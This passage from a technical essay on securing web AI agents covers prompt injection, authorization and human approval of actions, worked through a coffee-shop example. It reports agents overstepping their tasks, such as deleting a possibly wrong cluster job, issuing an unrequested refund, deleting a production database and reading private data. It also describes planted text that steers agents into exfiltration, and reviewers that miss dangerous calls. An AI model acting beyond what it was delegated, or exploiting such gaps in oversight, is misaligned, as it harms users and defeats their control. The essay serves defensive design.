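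The researchers tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. With protection, the agents completed about as many tasks as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack succeeded in a separate test based on WASP. Some tasks on the software site GitLab required the agent to read free text, such as a feature request, and the user had to approve that text before the agent saw it.

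Someone has to write rules that mark which parts of a page to hide. Each of three real websites needed 15 to 30 rules, and a language model that saw only the structure of the pages could write most of them. The model missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit but about 8% of them on GitLab, and an attacker could use any group it missed.

A hypermedia API should make it easier to mask text that customers write, because its format already separates controls from data. In Siren, the shop's own controls are in "actions" and "links", and a customer's review would be a value in "properties". If the shop marks the fields that customers write, the harness can mask them without interpreting a page layout. This would largely protect the agent from links planted in reviews, since it would never see the reviews.

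Even with this method, a hostile review could make the second model give a wrong answer, such as that the shop is closed today. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the site's owner is honest, so false labels and hidden instructions from the shop itself would reach the agent unchanged.

### Planning before reading

A stricter approach keeps the planning model from seeing the service's responses. That model writes a complete program for the task, with branches for different situations, using only the user's request and approved descriptions. A second model reads the pages and reports what they contain, but it can't change the program, so instructions on a page can't add a step. They can still influence which branch the program takes, and 65 of the 74 branch steering attacks (87.8%) succeeded against a system of this kind.

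Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, adds limits to each branch, such as which addresses the agent may contact and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks every request against these limits. None of the 199 attacks in their full benchmark succeeded, and COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the earlier system. The planning model also has to write the limits correctly, which it did in 28 of the 30 cases that the researchers checked by hand. Of the other two, one was too strict and one would have let an unauthorized request through.

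COBRA makes an agent less flexible. On 361 ordinary computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% when it could react freely to the screen and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute such losses to the difficulty of anticipating what the interface will look like. At the busy coffee shop, the planner would have needed to include a branch for pickup times before they had appeared anywhere.

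COBRA also depends on the kind of advance description that hypermedia was supposed to replace. It needs an approved list of a site's operations to restrict anything beyond which sites the agent contacts. When it has that list, links can still show which approved operations are currently available, but they can't add new ones. Masking allows more discovery but requires trusting the service.

Checking the agent's requests cannot reveal what happens inside the server. COBRA blocked 1,210 of 1,223 attacks from MCPTox. In the other 13, the harmful call used the same tool and arguments as the legitimate one, and only the server's hidden behavior differed. If the coffee shop received a correct payment request for $4.20 and charged the card twice, the request would pass all of these checks, and the user would discover the second charge on the card statement.

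## Does being offered an action mean the agent may take it?

An honest shop with accurate labels can still offer an action that the agent shouldn't take. Suppose a barista asks an agent to cancel order 59 because the customer has changed their mind. By the time the agent fetches the order, the customer has paid, and the response contains "refund", which baristas may use, instead of "cancel". A refund would leave the customer in the same position as a cancellation, so a helpful model could easily choose it. But the barista asked the agent to cancel an unpaid order and didn't mention a refund.

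### Offered, permitted and delegated

The example involves three sets of actions. The first is A(s, u) from the coffee order, the controls that the server offers to user u in state s. The second, P(u), contains everything that the user's account permits. The third, D(t), contains what the user meant to delegate for task t. An agent should act only where all three overlap:

$$a \in A(s, u) \cap P(u) \cap D(t)$$

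Suppose the barista also asked the agent to mark order 58 as ready and to waive the charge for order 60:

| Action | Does the shop offer it? | Does the account permit it? | Did the barista delegate it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark order 58 as ready | Yes | Yes | Yes | Do it |
| Cancel order 59 | No, the customer has paid | Yes, for unpaid orders | Yes | Report that it is too late |
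| Refund order 59 | Yes | Yes | No | Ask the barista |
| Waive the charge for order 60 | Yes, by mistake | No, only managers may | Yes | Report the server's refusal |

The agent can't see P(u) directly, so in the last row it learns of the limit only when the server refuses. The server can work out the first two sets but not D(t), which only the user knows. A short request rarely spells out D(t) in full. For example, somebody who orders a latte for at most $5 has clearly delegated the payment, even without using the word "pay".

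Coding agents already make mistakes about this third set. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks actions before they run, therefore has to decide whether the user authorized an action, not just whether the action is related to the user's goal.

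A missing option can make overreach more likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. This is useful if the user objected only to one way of doing the task, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose. An agent that tries "refund" because "cancel" is missing behaves in much the same way.

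### Why leaving out a link is not access control

Even if the shop never shows customers a "refund" action, a customer's agent can still send `POST /orders/59/refund`. It might guess the address from the pattern of other addresses or find it in published code. The server therefore has to check every request when it arrives, including who sent it, whether that person may act on this order, and whether the order's state allows the action. The Agentic AI Foundation compares the server that issues credentials to a passport office and the server that receives them to a bouncer, who applies the local rules at the door.

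Ideally, the same code decides whether to show a link and whether to accept the request. If a shop keeps two copies of its refund policy, they can become inconsistent, and then the shop may hide the refund link from customers but still grant a refund to anyone who sends the request.

When the server does make these checks, withholding links gives it further control. VMware's *Extend Your Existing APIs for Agentic Workflows with Spring HATEOAS* (2026), a webinar announcement, argues that with MCP, the rules about order and limits often end up in prompts or the agent's own code, while hypermedia keeps them on the server, where companies already enforce their policies. VMware is promoting its own software and gives no measurements, but the argument is sound, though limited.

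However, this control covers only the first two sets. The shop offered a refund for order 59 because the order's state and the barista's account allowed it. It had no information about what the barista had asked the agent to do.

### The confused deputy

An agent that works with several services can also misuse one service's permissions on behalf of another. Hardy (1988) gives the classic account of this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The operating system let the compiler write files in that directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote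 the company's billing records.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license to write in SYSX, and no way to specify which one to use. Blocking the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some of its programs soon needed more than two.

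An agent's harness may hold logins for a dozen services. Suppose it has one for the coffee shop and one for a courier, and the courier's response contains a link labelled "confirm delivery" that points to the shop's `/orders/59/refund`. When the agent follows the link, the harness attaches the barista's login because the request is going to the shop, and the shop pays the refund. The courier, which has no account at the shop, has used the barista's authority through the agent. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents on the web will produce confusable deputies "at superhuman rates".

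Existing rules mostly address a simpler mistake, in which the harness sends the shop's credentials to the courier. A service can issue an access token that works for only one recipient. According to spinchange's notes on the MCP specification, a server must refuse tokens meant for other services and must not forward a client's token when it calls another API. Neither rule stops the courier's link, because in that case the harness sends the shop's credentials to the shop.

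A harness could stop it by recording which service supplied each link and attaching the shop's login only to links from the shop. When an authorized call returns a resource that is new to the agent, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) similarly uses a separate check to decide whether to admit it. However, legitimate links between services would also lose their credentials or need approval. For example, the agent could open the courier's public tracking page from the shop's link but couldn't change the delivery address there.

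Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which identify an object and authorize their holder to use it. The user would have handed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. Semgrep recommends the same idea for web agents. On the web, the nearest equivalent is a link with a long, unguessable code that works for anyone who has it. The courier couldn't construct such a link for a refund, because the shop would never have given it the code. An agent offered an action through such a link does have the server's permission to take it. But so does anyone who finds the link in the agent's logs, and the server's permission doesn't mean that the barista has asked for a refund.

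### Hide the action or refuse it?

Suppose the barista asks the agent to raise the price of a latte, which only head office may do. A service can leave the action out of the list it sends the agent, or include it and refuse the call.

MINT, the server platform described earlier, leaves out operations that the caller may not use, so an agent asked to change a price can report only that it found no way to do so. In Pan and Hou's work-order system, every member of an organization can see every tool the organization has published, and the server refuses calls that the member's role doesn't allow. For example, a store clerk's agent may see a tool for changing a brand's settings. The agent can explain that the tool exists but the clerk's role doesn't allow its use, so the clerk knows to ask someone else.

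Showing every tool has the usual drawbacks of a long list, and it also leads to calls that are bound to fail and lets a hijacked agent see which powerful operations exist. Neither project compares the two approaches, so there is no measurement of how often a good explanation outweighs these drawbacks.

The choice affects only what the model sees, and MINT also checks each call. Marron describes further limits on what a call can do while it runs. Each operation declares the addresses it will use, and the platform blocks access to any others. If a condition fails, the platform stops the task and can also undo the task's changes. Neither developers nor agents can alter the record of events, which includes the user's approvals.

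A hypermedia service could combine the two approaches by naming an unavailable action without giving its address:

```
"unavailable": [
  { "name": "change-price",
    "reason": "Only head office can change prices." }
]
```

The model could explain the refusal but would have no control to use. The shop could also leave secret operations out of this list.

### Four checks before a call runs

Pan and Hou's server first checks that the input has the right format. It then applies four checks to each call:

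1. **Capability.** The server looks up whether the user's role may use the tool at all. A store manager may create maintenance tickets but may not change a brand's settings.
2. **Object scope.** The server checks which records the user may act on, using a hierarchy of organization, brand, store and user. A manager who searches for tickets gets only those of the manager's own stores.
3. **Risk.** Each tool has a base level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical), and the server adjusts it for the particular call.
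4. **Approval.** If the result is 2 or more, the server suspends the call until somebody approves it.

The server adds one level for each of five conditions: the call affects more than ten records, contains more than five items, affects another brand, overwrites published content, or can't be undone. It subtracts one level if the call affects a single record and another if it stays within the user's own store. The total is kept between 0 and 3.

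Applied to a chain of coffee shops, with a refund tool whose base level is medium, the rules give these results:

| | One refund | Thirty refunds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 1 | 1 |
| Can't be undone | +1 | +1 |
| Own store only | −1 | −1 |
| Single record | −1 | 0 |
| More than ten records | 0 | +1 |
| More than five items | 0 | +1 |
| Final level | 0, runs without approval | 3, needs approval |

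The adjustments limit how much damage one mistaken call can do. But the refund for order 59, which nobody asked for, passes all four checks because none of them concerns D(t). The chain could mark the tool as always needing approval, as Pan and Hou did for 20 of their 85 tools, but then every legitimate refund would also have to wait for a person.

When a call needs approval, the server saves its exact parameters and later runs the call with them, so the agent can't change the amount in the meantime. The agent can work on other things while it waits. Over four weeks, the system handled 1,247 calls that changed data and raised the risk level unnecessarily for 23 of them (1.8%). Pan and Hou don't report how many risky calls ran without approval.

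### Permission granted before the actions are known

Most services handle permission through OAuth. The user approves one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "manage orders", and the program receives an access token that covers them. With hypermedia, this approval comes at the start of a task, when the agent knows only the entry point, so nobody on the user's side can tell which permissions it will need.

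The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorization optional, and servers that use it face the same difficulty. According to Spinchange's notes, a general-purpose client usually knows too little about a service to choose narrow scopes. Unless the server asks for particular scopes, the client requests all available ones and lets the authorization server and the user decide which to grant.

The alternative is to start with a few low-risk permissions and ask for more when an action needs them. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* quotes this as MCP's security advice. This approach suits hypermedia because the user would be asked when the refund link is there. But under MCP's July 2026 revision, the client adds each new scope to those it already holds (Descope describes the change), so the agent's authority tends to grow as it works. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives an example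 in its September article *MCP*. A user grants an administrator's scope when connecting a server, and three hours later the agent uses it to delete a production database. The token is still valid, and MCP has no standard way for the server to require a fresh confirmation from a person.

Even a narrow, recent scope covers a kind of action rather than a particular one. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but the scope doesn't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include the amount and the payee, but each call then needs its own grant. The extension also can't express an amount that depends on another service's answer, such as a quarter of the user's bank balance.

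Their alternative, PAuth, uses the task itself as the permission:

1. The harness sends the user's request to every server involved.
2. Each server has a language model translate the request into a short program, and works out from it which calls to expect.
3. Servers sign the values they return, so that the next server can verify where an amount came from.
4. A server accepts a call that matches its expectations and otherwise asks the user.

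If the task is to pay Citi a quarter of the user's Citi balance from an account at another bank, and the balance is $400, the other bank accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It questions a payment of $101, or a payment to anyone else. In the barista's case, the shop would expect a cancellation and would question the refund. Unlike scopes, PAuth therefore gives the server some information about D(t).

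Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a payee. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It accepted 71 of the tasks as originally worded without further questions. The other 29 left something open, such as the time for a reservation, and PAuth accepted them too once the researchers had completed the wording. The researchers also constructed the deviating calls themselves, and they acknowledge that the tasks were favorable. With vaguer requests, the user would get more questions.

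Each server has to do its own translation, which cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model. Each server also receives the whole request, so the coffee shop might learn about the user's banking. PAuth is also a poor match for runtime discovery, because the servers work out the expected calls at the start. An action that the shop added during the task would lead to a question, and so would the pickup time, which the user never specified.

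### Safe and unsafe requests

HTTP has a much simpler way to divide actions, which applies to any action, including one nobody anticipated. The standard, as quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, calls a method safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only". GET is safe, and POST is not. An early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, explains that software represents its user, so it should make the user aware of actions that could have unexpected consequences. If GET only retrieves things, a browser can present the other methods differently.

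The service also has a duty to make its links safe to follow. W3C's *Safe interactions* states that software takes on no obligations by fetching a page, and that it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card when followed. Search engines follow such links automatically, and so would an agent.

A harness can therefore send GET requests freely and ask the user before sending any others. This takes almost no work to build, but the convention depends on the service's honesty, as the section on misleading labels explained. It also doesn't separate minor actions from serious ones. Choosing a pickup time requires a PUT request, so the harness would ask the user about it just as it would about a payment.

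An agent can also go beyond its task by reading data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant that handled email and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed actions nobody had requested, such as reading the user's bank transactions and private messages. On a typical web API, both would be GET requests, which the harness would send without asking.

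Some participants in Yan's experiment instead set rules based on an action's consequences. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Such rules can cover actions that didn't exist when the user set the rules, as long as something assigns each action to a category. In a separate test, Yan had a language model categorize tools from their descriptions. A "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, even though none of the descriptions were deliberately misleading.

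### Previews and approval

Before the agent takes an action that can't be undone, the service can show what the action would do. In Pan and Hou's system, the preview of a new maintenance ticket shows which store and employee the server has selected, and the agent then confirms or stops. A coffee shop could answer a refund request with the amount, the card and a "confirm" control. A preview takes another request, and previews and final checks account for most of the time Pan and Hou's interface added. Previews help mainly against honest mistakes, because a dishonest shop can write a false preview as easily as a false label.

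The harness can also ask the user to approve the action, but the user needs the right information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an external auditor to receive only the totals of some invoices. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file, `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless unless they know what went into the file several steps earlier.

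They tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each kind. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact input as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
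| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it took about twice as much time. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. In practice, people would probably do worse with all four prompts, because half of the requests in the study were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

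Users lose their suspicion after approving hundreds of harmless requests. Researchers call this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

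Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

Rules set in advance don't necessarily reduce the problem. Yan's 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first set rules by category blocked only 40%. Yan added participants to the second group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The second group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which left most decisions for later and did little to define D(t) in advance. They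 then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, but it still misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and 17% of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorize overwriting a project's history.

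A hypermedia agent would be harder to review in this way. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the services' responses, which keeps planted instructions away from it. It could recognize `POST /orders/59/refund` as a refund, but it could not tell what a call to an address such as `/a/7f3c` does. The harness would have to pass on the control's label, which the service wrote and which could therefore contain planted instructions.

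People review long series of prompts poorly, so a harness should ask only when the answer matters. For the barista, it could fetch the orders and mark order 58 as ready without asking. It would then ask only about the refund, and could show the amount next to the barista's original request to cancel.
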